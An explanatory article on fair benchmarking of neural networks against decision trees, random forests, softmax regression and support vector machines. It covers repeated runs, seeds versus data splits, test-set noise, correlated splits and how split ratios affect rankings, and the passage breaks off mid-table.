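# How to compare neural networks with classical classifiers fairly: repeated runs, data splits and small accuracy gaps

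## What is being compared when a neural network is set against a random forest?

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to junk or not junk, or a photographed cell to one of several cell types. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class someone has already recorded. Many methods can do this, and the best one varies by dataset, so researchers often train several on the same data and publish a table of their accuracies. A typical table compares a neural network with four classical classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, softmax regression and a support vector machine.

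The differences at the top of such tables can be too small to mean anything. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) cites a public contest on classifying tissue images in which the leading algorithms were statistically indistinguishable, although the leaderboard ranked them. To judge whether a ranking is reliable, one first has to know what is being scored and what the scores measure.

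### The five classifiers

A decision tree is a set of if-then questions about an input's features (its measured properties), such as whether a flower's petal is wider than 0.8 cm. The training algorithm is greedy. At each node it picks the question that best separates the classes, then repeats the search in each branch. Chance plays little part in this process. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) mostly breaks ties between equally good questions, unless the user restricts the search to a random subset of features. But small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*.

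A random forest is a collection of such trees that vote on the class. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) trained each tree on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the training examples, and considered only a small random group of features at each node. Voting can greatly reduce the error rate. On a dataset of 990 vowels in 11 classes, Breiman's individual trees were wrong about 30% of the time, while the forest was wrong 3.4% of the time.

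Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, exponentiates each sum, and divides each result by the total of the results to give probabilities that add up to one. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* explains that with a regularization term, a penalty that typically discourages large weights, there is exactly one best setting of the weights. A training run that reaches this optimum ends with the same weights wherever it started.

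A support vector machine places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training points, and only the points at or near the boundary determine its position. Whether training involves chance depends on the software. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* describes a standard version, SVC, that is not random unless the user asks for probability estimates, and a faster version for straight boundaries, LinearSVC, that can give slightly different results on identical data.

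A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Different starting weights can lead to different accuracies because training can settle on different final weights, as scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)* notes. The random seed can also determine which examples share a batch and, with early stopping, which examples the program sets aside to decide when to stop, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.neural_network.MLPClassifier*.

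### Accuracy, and the score of a constant guess

Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct, and the error rate is one minus the accuracy. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, writes the error rate as the average of the 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Below, a "point" means one percentage point of accuracy.

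A model's measured accuracy depends on which examples it is scored on. The training set is the data from which the algorithm fits its rule. Accuracy on those examples usually overstates how well the model will do on new ones, since it can memorise them, so researchers hold back a test set and score the model on that. Many methods also need a validation set, taken from the training part, to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate of a network) or to decide when training should stop. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, class all data used in this way as development data and reserve "test" for data that play no role in building the model.

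Even on a clean test set, accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 50 of them are ill. A rule that calls everybody healthy is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but finds no patients. Now suppose a trained classifier finds 40 of the 50 patients and wrongly flags 50 of the 950 healthy people as ill. It is right 40 + 900 = 940 times, so its accuracy is 94%, lower than that of the rule that finds no patients. A table of accuracies should therefore include the score from always guessing the most common class. A classifier with 96% accuracy looks excellent if that baseline is 50% but barely useful if it is 95%. When the classes also differ in importance, as they do here, accuracy is probably the wrong measure for ranking classifiers.

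### A trained model or a learning algorithm?

In a results table, "the random forest" can mean either a trained model or a learning algorithm. The trained model is the particular collection of trees produced by one run, meaning one complete training and evaluation. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a trained model. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the machine, so it wants the best trained model it can find. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships a product that keeps learning from the messages each user flags. It will never see most of the resulting models, so it has to choose the learning algorithm that tends to produce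 good ones.

For the blood-cell company, the quantity of interest is the error rate of one fixed rule on future cells. For the mail company it is an average. Eve and colleagues define it in a form that, with slightly simpler symbols, looks like this:

$$
\mathrm{Err}_n(A) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,[\,\mathrm{err}_T(A(D,s))\,]\,\big]\Big]
$$

Here *A* is the learning algorithm, *D* a training set of *n* examples, *s* the random seed, and *A(D,s)* the trained model. The term err<sub>T</sub> is that model's error rate on a test set *T*, and each 𝔼 stands for an average. The innermost average is over all possible seeds for one training set, the next is over all training sets of size *n* that could have been drawn, and the outermost is over test sets. Nobody can compute all of this, so an experiment estimates it from a limited number of runs.

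Comparing two trained models can give the opposite result from comparing the learning algorithms that produced them. Suppose that only two training sets (A and B) and two seeds (1 and 2) exist, and that the test set is so large that its own noise is negligible. Trained on A, the network has an error rate of 8% with seed 1 and 10% with seed 2; trained on B, it has 11% and 13%. Its average is 10.5%. The forest has an error rate of 9% when trained on A and 10% when trained on B, whatever the seed, for an average of 9.5%. A researcher who uses only training set A and seed 1 will correctly find that the trained network beats the trained forest by one percentage point, and is the better of the two to deploy. But the forest is the better learning algorithm here, because its average error rate is one point lower.

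Researchers mostly want to compare algorithms rather than particular trained models. Eve and colleagues say this of the machine-learning literature in general, though they allow that comparing trained models may be enough for deployment. Dietterich counts the questions about choosing between algorithms among the most important for experimental research. A sentence like "random forests outperform neural networks on this task" is a claim about what would happen if somebody else collected similar data and trained both again. A single run per classifier cannot support that claim, because it compares only two trained models, to within the noise of the test set, and contributes one draw to each of the averages in the formula. How much the draws differ has to be measured, and Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data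 sampling, starting weights and hyperparameter choices all affect results markedly.

One paper can compare both learning algorithms and particular trained models. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukemia detection, reports the main scores of three deep networks as means over three seeds, but its pairwise significance tests use only the models from one seed. The means therefore describe the learning algorithms, though only across seeds, while the tests compare particular trained models. The study runs its support vector machine only once, on the ground that it trains deterministically. This makes it unnecessary to vary the seed, but the score could still change with different training data, which is the variation covered by the middle average in the formula.

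The definition treats tuning as part of the algorithm. Eve and colleagues include any hyperparameter search, early stopping or choice among saved versions of a model, provided it uses only the training data. A study therefore compares one network design, tuned in one way, with one implementation of a random forest, tuned in its own way, rather than the two families as a whole. The subscript *n* means that the ranking holds for training sets of a given size, which is smaller than the full dataset when some data is held out for testing. Raschka points out that this doesn't change the ranking if it affects all the classifiers equally, as when accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65% each fall by ten points. But a network might gain more from the missing examples than a decision tree would, and then the order could change. Dietterich states explicitly that such comparisons assume the relative difference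 between two algorithms changes only slowly with the size of the training set.

When data is scarce, researchers sometimes have to compare algorithms in order to choose between the models they produced. If every example was used to train the two final models, none are left to test them on. Dietterich writes that some researchers then find out which algorithm usually does better on training sets of about that size, and pick the model it produced.

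### Standard deviation, standard error and paired difference

The scores from several runs can be summarized by their mean and standard deviation. Suppose a network scores 88%, 92% and 90% on three splits, each of which divides the data into a training part and a test part. The mean is 90%. The standard deviation measures how much the individual scores differ from one another. The deviations from the mean are −2, 2 and 0 points, and their squares add up to 8. Dividing 8 by 2, which is one less than the number of runs, gives 4. The standard deviation is the square root of 4, or 2 percentage points.

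The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is. If the runs are independent, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, makes the same distinction for medical authors, explaining that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error reflects the precision of the mean. With more independent runs, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation approaches the true spread of the results. A result such as "90 ± 2" is therefore hard to interpret unless the table specifies which of the two it reports.

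If a forest scores 87%, 90% and 87% on the same three splits, its mean is 88% and its standard deviation is about 1.7 points. Subtracting the forest's score from the network's on each split gives paired differences of 1, 2 and 3 points, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The differences vary less than either set of scores because an easy test set tends to raise both classifiers' scores and a hard one tends to lower both, and subtraction removes this shared effect.

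*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Logistic Regression for Calibrated Classification of Pulsar Candidates* (2026) follows this design. Each seed produces one 80/20 split, all the models train and test on it, and the paper reports the mean paired difference with its standard error. However, the classical score for each seed and each measure of performance comes from whichever classical model did best. This makes the test deliberately hard for the partly quantum model, but no single learning algorithm could reproduce these classical scores, since choosing the best model each time requires looking at the test scores.

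### An invented example

The experiment in the table below is imaginary. It has 1,000 labelled examples in four equally common classes, so always guessing the same class gives 25% accuracy. This size is realistic, since Eve and colleagues report that more than half of the most heavily used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. Each of ten random splits has 800 training examples and 200 test examples. The splits are stratified, meaning that both parts keep the class proportions of the full dataset. Every classifier is trained and tested once on each split.

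| Classifier | Mean accuracy over ten splits | Mean error rate | Average number correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.5% | 9.5% | 181 |
| Random forest | 89.0% | 11.0% | 178 |
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 11.5% | 177 |
| Softmax regression | 86.0% | 14.0% | 172 |
| Decision tree | 83.0% | 17.0% | 166 |

The network's scores and the forest's scores each have a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the splits, and their paired differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, so pairing removed much of the noise.

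With 200 test examples, each one counts for half a percentage point of accuracy, so the network's 1.5-point lead over the forest is a difference of three examples, 181 correct against 178. If the network had got two more wrong and the forest two more right, the forest would have led by 180 to 179.

Ten splits are better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because they all reuse the same 1,000 examples. Any two training sets of 800 share about 640 examples on average. Dividing the standard deviation of 2.0 points by √10 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the mean difference, but this calculation assumes independent runs. The true uncertainty of the 1.5-point lead is likely to be larger.

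## What changes from run to run, and what should each repetition change?

A neural network can score 90% in one run and 89% in the next when only the random seed changes, and 87% in a third run on a different split of the same data. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, described reporting a single run as common practice in computer vision. Averaging more runs helps because chance errors partly cancel, but only errors that differ between runs can do so. It therefore matters which sources of randomness each repetition changes.

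### Sources of variation in the five classifiers

Two sources lie in the data and affect every classifier: which examples end up in the test set, and which remain for training.

Other variation comes from the training procedure. In a random forest, it comes from resampling examples and features. In a neural network, the sources include the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of validation examples for early stopping. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) also includes dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training and helps keep the network from memorising the training data.

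Hyperparameter search adds variation to any classifier the researcher tunes. A random search tries randomly drawn settings. A grid search tries a fixed list of settings, but someone has to choose that list, and the winning setting still depends on which examples the search used for validation.

Numerical noise also varies between runs. Computers round their results, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs with identical seeds can give different results. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different models of graphics processor and from different versions of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They failed to make one of their five training programs perfectly repeatable. Raste and colleagues, using ordinary processors, got the same result all 50 times they trained and tested with the same seeds on a dataset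 of Californian house prices.

| Source of variation | Neural network | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Softmax regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training examples | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Starting weights | yes | no | no | no | only if training stops short of the optimum |
| Order of the data | yes | no | no | in some software | in some software |
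| Dropout | if used | no | no | no | no |
| Validation examples for early stopping | if used | no | no | no | if used |
| Random resampling of examples or features | no | yes | only with random feature subsets | no | no |
| Hyperparameter search | if tuned | if tuned | if tuned | if tuned | if tuned |
| Numerical noise | mainly on graphics processors | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely |

Suppose a researcher trains a support vector machine ten times with ten seeds, always on the same 800 training examples and 200 test examples. In the standard software, each run repeats the same calculation, so the ten scores will be identical and their standard deviation will be zero. If a neural network's ten scores on the same split have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, that difference doesn't show that the support vector machine is more dependable.

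*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on every measured task across three runs of one model with different seeds. Its developers warn against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same test items, and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty.

### Which source matters most?

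Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five tasks: recognising objects in small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. The last task used a small network and the others used deep ones. The study took about eight years of graphics-processor time. Later work, including that of Eve and colleagues, builds on its results.

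For each task, they fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values. They then changed one source of variation across 200 seeds and held the others constant. To vary the data, they drew each training set from the available examples with replacement (bootstrapping) and tested on the examples not drawn.

The choice of data caused the most variation. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. Even that is large enough to matter, because half the variance means a standard deviation about 0.7 times as large. The sources also interact, so their separate variances don't add up to the total.

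To measure the variance from hyperparameter search, the team repeated each search 20 times, with 200 trials per search and everything else held fixed. On average, the three search methods they tried caused as much variance as the starting weights. On the tasks for which they compiled published results, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one record to the next.

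This study contains no forests or support vector machines, but Raste and colleagues at Wells Fargo compared networks with forests and boosted trees (which add small trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far). They trained each method 50 times with different seeds on one split, then 50 times on different splits with one seed. On the two classification datasets, they measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the 50 scores.

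| Dataset | Method | AUC range over 50 splits | AUC range over 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray telescope (19,020 examples) | Neural network | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| | Random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Home mortgages (1 million examples) | Neural network | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| | Random forest | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.017 | 0.004 |

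The methods vary by similar amounts when the split changes, but when only the seed changes, the network's range is more than three times the forest's on the telescope data and almost nine times on the mortgage data. A study that changes only the seed will therefore make the forest look far steadier than the network. The seed has little effect on the forest, because voting over hundreds of trees averages out most of its randomness, and no effect on the support vector machine, which looks perfectly steady in such a study.

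The number of random components in a method doesn't predict how much its scores will vary. Raste and colleagues also trained a network without dropout or shuffling, so that only its starting weights were random. On three of the four datasets, its scores varied more across seeds than the full network's did. On data about bicycle rentals, they also tried every combination of ten splits and ten seeds. All the methods did best on the same three splits, and all did worst on one other split. Taking the difference between two methods' scores on each split removes this shared effect.

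Scores can vary more between seeds than the sampling error of the test set would suggest. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted a large language model to reason in Greek and trained the same configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, while they put the sampling error of their 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points. With three runs, they could narrow the standard deviation across seeds only to between 2.3 and 27.7 points. The one low score looks more like an occasional training failure than steady noise. A network that sometimes fails to learn needs repeated training even if the test set is large.

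### How noisy is a test set of 200?

A simple model explains much of the variation from data. Suppose a trained classifier has a probability *p* of being right on any new example, and its errors on different examples are independent. Testing it on *m* examples is then like tossing a biased coin *m* times. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

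$$
\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}
$$

For an accuracy of 90% and 200 test examples, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points. In the invented example, the network's scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points across splits, so the small test sets alone could account for most of that variation. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the formula with the spread they observed when bootstrapping their three classification tasks and found a reasonable match.

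The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. With 800 examples the standard deviation would be 1.1 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.3. If errors come in clusters, for example because several photographs show the same patient, the formula underestimates the noise.

Much of the variation in test accuracy between training runs is also test-set noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) compared networks from repeated training runs on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks differed substantially in accuracy on the test set but very little in accuracy on the wider population of images from which the test set came. Jordan also found that their errors on different test examples were roughly independent, after accounting for some examples being harder than others.

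An invented test set shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that every trained network gets 170 of 200 examples right and the same 10 wrong, and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the remaining 20. The average accuracy is (170 + 20 × ½)/200, or 90%. From one seed to the next, the 20 uncertain examples behave like coin tosses, so the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(20 × ¼), about 2.2 examples or 1.1 points. On a test set a thousand times as large with the same mix of examples, the coin tosses would almost cancel, and all the networks would score close to 90%.

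Eve and colleagues divide test-set noise into two parts. The shared part is the error that any model trained on the split would make because the test set happens to contain more or fewer hard cases than usual. The fit-specific part comes from which of the uncertain examples a particular trained model gets wrong. In the invented test set, the total variance is 4.5 squared points (a standard deviation of about 2.1 points), of which 3.25 is shared and 1.25 is fit-specific.

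Averaging over ten seeds on this split divides the fit-specific part of the variance by ten but does not change the shared part. The variance falls from 4.5 to 3.25 + 0.125, or about 3.4, and the standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 1.8 points. Even a thousand seeds would not bring the standard deviation below 1.8. For a support vector machine that trains without randomness, the fit-specific part is already zero, so extra seeds do not reduce the variance.

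### What each repetition should change

Bouthillier and colleagues say that each repetition should ideally use a new data split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search. With *k* repetitions and *T* settings per search, this takes about *k* × *T* trainings, or 20,000 for 100 repetitions and 200 settings. Searching once and reusing the chosen settings in every repetition takes about *k* + *T* trainings, or 300. In their experiments, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search.

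The lower-compute method is biased, because settings that suit the first split may not suit the others. How much the bias matters depends on what else changes between repetitions. To test this, the team ran the method 20 times for each task and measured how much its averages varied.

When only the starting weights changed, the average improved little beyond the first run. Even on the most favourable task, 100 repetitions were equivalent to about two ideal ones. Changing only the data made 100 repetitions equivalent to between two and ten ideal ones, depending on the task. Changing everything except the hyperparameters raised the upper end to 100 with no extra computation, though the least favourable task still levelled off at the equivalent of two. A single hyperparameter search can therefore remain a serious limitation, but a researcher who can run only one should vary everything else.

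Randomizing more of the setup between runs makes the average score more precise, even though individual scores become noisier. Runs that share a split, a data order and a set of hyperparameters also share any error those choices introduce, and averaging cannot remove that shared error.

### Why the average stops improving

The same reasoning limits what new splits can do, because they all come from one dataset. Let *s*² be the variance of one split's score and τ the covariance between the scores of two different splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For *K* splits there are *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by *K* to get an average divides its variance by *K*², so

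$$
\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\,\tau}{K^2} = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau
$$

As *K* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second approaches τ. If the 1,000 examples happen to be easier than the population they came from, that bias affects every split, so revealing it takes new data rather than more splits.

A single experiment does not reveal τ directly. Eve and colleagues quote an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio (2003), who set τ equal to *s*² times the share of the data held out for testing. With 80/20 splits, τ is 0.2*s*².

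The spread between splits of one dataset understates *s*, because it leaves out the chance variation that all the splits share. On average, the squared standard deviation across splits equals *s*² − τ. For the invented network, 2.2² = 4.84 therefore estimates 0.8*s*², so *s*² is about 6.05 and *s* is about 2.5 points. The table uses these values.

| Number of splits | Standard error of the network's mean, allowing for overlap | Standard error if the splits were independent (2.2/√*K*) |
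|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

With ten splits, the uncertainty of the network's 90.5% mean accuracy is almost twice what the usual formula gives, and with 100 splits it is about five times the formula's value. These figures apply to one classifier's mean, so the uncertainty of the network's lead over the forest has to be calculated from the paired differences.

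### How much do more splits help in practice?

By this approximation, five splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its lower limit, so further splits seem hardly worthwhile. Eve and colleagues tested this on datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. They treated a small part of each dataset as all the data they had, and used a large set of the remaining examples to measure each trained model's accuracy almost exactly. They could then measure how far an average over *K* splits was from the true value.

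They express the benefit as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to be as precise as the average over *K* splits. If ten splits have a gain of 4, testing on 200 examples in each split is as precise as testing once on 800. The table shows gains for three algorithms on a simulated task with 1,000 training examples, where the goal was to predict a number instead of a class. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Extremely randomised trees are similar to random forests but add more randomness to each tree's questions.

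| Algorithm | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

The first two algorithms level off near 5 because a test set with 20% of the data can grow only fivefold before it includes the whole dataset. If models from different splits all make the same mistakes, testing an example a second time adds no information, so the gain cannot exceed 5. The network exceeds this limit because its mistakes differ from one split to the next, so a second test of the same example adds some information. Its gain kept growing noticeably up to about 100 splits.

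The real datasets gave similar results. Four image networks, trained on 400 tissue images, had gains of 4.6 to 5.9 after five splits and 7.6 to 11.1 after 20. Three language models, trained on 1,000 restaurant and business reviews, had gains of 6.1 to 11.1 after 20 splits. These estimates come from 50 repetitions each and are rough. The highest image gain, 11.1, has a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.7. Eve and colleagues also checked against their larger simulations and found that estimates from 50 repetitions tend to be 3 to 14% too high.

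A gain of 10 applies only to the noise of testing, because the calculation subtracts each trained model's true accuracy from its test score. The total uncertainty of the average may not have fallen tenfold, since a different set of 1,000 examples might have produced better or worse models across all the splits. This part of the uncertainty belongs to τ in the formula above, and extra splits of the same data don't reduce it.

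Hyperparameter tuning does not remove the benefit of extra splits. When the researchers ran a grid search inside every training set, the small network's gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 to 14.2, while that of the extremely randomised trees changed from 4.3 to 3.8. The search chose different network designs on different splits, so the networks made more varied mistakes, but it chose almost the same settings for the trees each time.

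### New splits or new seeds at equal cost

A researcher who can train a model 20 times could use a new split each time, or keep one split and change only the seed. Eve and colleagues compared these two options, again on simulated data but with 100 training examples, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 new datasets.

| Algorithm | Sample gain, 20 new splits | Sample gain, 20 seeds on one split |
|---|---|---|
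| Ridge regression | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 6.7 | 2.1 |

For every algorithm, new splits made the standard deviation of the average 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller than new seeds did. Ridge regression involves no chance, so its 20 runs on one split were identical. In the extremely randomised trees, the fit-specific part made up only 1% of the test noise, since each forest of 200 trees already averages out its own randomness. In the network it made up 55%, and the other 45% was shared, so the gain from new seeds can't exceed 1/0.45, or 2.2, however many the researcher tries.

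Seeds still matter, since each new split should come with a new seed. Where a field uses one official test set of 10,000 examples or more, the noise from testing is small and there may be no choice of split, so repeated training on the official split is a reasonable way to measure the remaining variation.

### Checking after three splits

Eve and colleagues also devised a check that shows early on whether more splits are likely to help. It uses the examples that two splits both test. For each of them, one records whether the first model was wrong and whether the second model was wrong, then calculates the correlation between the two records. The average correlation over all pairs of splits, multiplied by the test fraction, is the "redundancy". With a test fraction of 20%, it can be at most 0.2, which would mean that the models always fail on the same examples. If ω is the redundancy, the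 gain from *K* splits is roughly

$$
G_K \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}
$$

With 20 splits, a redundancy of 0.2 gives a gain of about 4, and a redundancy of 0.05 gives a gain of about 10. In the simulations with 1,000 training examples, the redundancy after three splits was 0.18 for the extremely randomised trees and 0.065 for the small network, which is consistent with the network's larger gain.

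The check is better at identifying cases where one can stop. Eve and colleagues applied it to 12,150 simulated runs under a preregistered plan. Of the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, none reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. Of the third with the lowest redundancy, only about one in three reached a gain of 7. On the tissue images, ranking 36 combinations of network, training size and performance measure by redundancy nearly reversed their ranking by gain (rank correlation −0.90).

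In the invented example, two test sets of 200 share about 40 examples on average. Three splits make three pairs, which gives about 120 shared tests. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets about 12 of these wrong, and a correlation based on so few errors is unreliable. Five splits make ten pairs and about 400 shared tests, which seems a safer basis for a decision when accuracy is high.

### How many runs can the budget buy?

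The total training time usually depends mostly on the network, because the four classical classifiers train quickly on 800 examples. Running the forest on 100 splits and the network on ten adds little to the comparison, since only the ten splits they share give paired differences. The numbers below therefore apply to every classifier. They are a judgement based on the measurements above, and a study that has to detect a gap of a particular size needs a separate calculation.

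With a small budget, five runs are a sensible minimum, each with a new split and a new seed. If the budget allows only one hyperparameter search, its settings can be reused across runs, but later test sets will include some of the examples that guided the search, so the scores may be slightly too high. A smaller search inside each training set avoids this.

A medium budget allows 10 to 20 splits with a search inside each one. After five splits, the researcher can calculate the redundancy of the classifiers that matter most for the conclusion. If the redundancy is close to the test fraction for all of them, ten splits are enough. If it is low for the network, going on to 20 is worthwhile.

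With a large budget, 50 to 100 splits can still help for a network with low redundancy. Beyond that, the simulations show little further improvement, and the money is probably better spent on labelling more examples, which lowers the floor that more splits cannot lower. A second or third seed on each split helps show how much of the variation comes from training, but it improves the estimate of the average less than new splits would for the same budget.

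### Why the best run is not the result

Reporting only the best of ten runs inflates a network's score. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented test set with 20 uncertain examples, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 points, so the best of ten seeds would score about 91.7% although the true average is 90%. That 1.7-point difference is larger than the network's lead over the forest in the main example. The support vector machine would gain nothing from this selection because its score does not change with the seed.

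Picking the best of ten seeds inflates AUC by 0.016 on average, and picking the best of 100 inflates it by 0.026, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets. The ratio between the two matches a normal distribution, in which the best of 100 lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and almost disappears at 5,000. Picking the best run therefore distorts results most on small datasets, where a comparison also most needs repeated runs.

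*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) defines "seed hacking" as choosing seeds that make a new method look better than its rival. To simulate it, the researchers randomly drew ten of 500 runs on the CIFAR-10 images and presented the best three as the results of a "proposed method". Any improvement a test then detected was a false discovery.

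*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts choosing a seed on validation data as a safe use, because the seed is a hyperparameter like any other and the test set plays no part in the choice. The selection is then part of the learning algorithm, so the researcher should repeat it on every split and report the average test score of the selected networks. Selecting a seed may not improve accuracy much, though. If trained networks differ as little on the wider population as Jordan found, the best seed's lead on the validation set is mostly due to chance in which examples that set contains.

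### Averaging scores and combining predictions

Averaging the accuracies of ten networks estimates how accurate one network trained with this algorithm will be. Letting the ten networks vote on each example creates a new classifier, called an ensemble, which is often more accurate than its members. Suppose three networks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Their average accuracy is 90%. The majority vote is wrong only if at least two networks are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the vote is right 97.2% of the time. Real networks gain less because they share many of their errors.

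A random forest is an ensemble, and the vote among its trees is part of the learning algorithm. A researcher may compare it with a vote of ten networks, but that is a different classifier from a single network and takes ten times as much training computation. The researcher also needs to measure the network ensemble's accuracy repeatedly, training ten new networks on every new split.

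## How should the data be divided into training and test sets?

Data are usually split 80/20 between training and test sets, mostly out of habit. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to reuse published models without programming, lists 80/20 as the conventional ratio but says there is no consensus on it. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) also calls it a convention and argues that the choice should balance two kinds of error.

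A larger test set measures accuracy more precisely, while a larger training set produces a model closer to the final one, which researchers normally train on all the data. With a 50/50 split, each model learns from only half of the examples, so its test accuracy tends to be lower than the final model's, as Baygin and colleagues point out. The table shows how precisely test sets of different sizes measure accuracy. It gives the standard deviation of measured accuracy that comes from the test set alone, using the binomial formula for a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

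| Split | Test examples out of 1,000 | Test-set noise | Test examples out of 100,000 | Test-set noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 500 | 1.3 points | 50,000 | 0.13 points |
| 70/30 | 300 | 1.7 points | 30,000 | 0.17 points |
| 80/20 | 200 | 2.1 points | 20,000 | 0.21 points |
| 90/10 | 100 | 3.0 points | 10,000 | 0.30 points |

The noise in measured accuracy depends on the number of test examples, not on their share of the data. A 90/10 split of 100,000 examples leaves 10,000 for testing, which is enough to measure accuracy to within a fraction of a point. According to *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates* (1998), for handwritten characters and an error rate of about 1%, 10,000 independent test characters guarantee with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one.

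The split ratio has less effect on noise when the researcher averages over many splits. Eve and colleagues quote an approximation in which the variance of such an average is at least the test fraction times the variance of a single split. For 1,000 examples, this minimum is 0.1 × 3.0² = 0.9 squared points with a 90/10 split and 0.5 × 1.34² = 0.9 with a 50/50 split, which is a standard deviation of about 0.95 points in both cases. The 90/10 design needs more splits to get near the minimum, but its models train on almost twice as much data.

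### Learning curves can cross

The ratio can also change which classifier wins. A learning curve shows how a classifier's error rate falls as the training set grows. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to the learning curves of decision trees, and Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review evidence that many other methods follow power laws or exponentials. A common form is

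$$
e(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}
$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data, and *b* and *α* determine how much error a small training set adds and how quickly that extra error shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose that in the invented example *α* is 1 for both leading classifiers, the network's error rate is 3.5 + 4,800/*n* percent, and the forest's is 9.5 + 1,200/*n* percent. The network would be much more accurate with unlimited data, but its error rate rises faster as data becomes scarce.

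| Split of 1,000 examples | Training examples | Network accuracy | Forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 500 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
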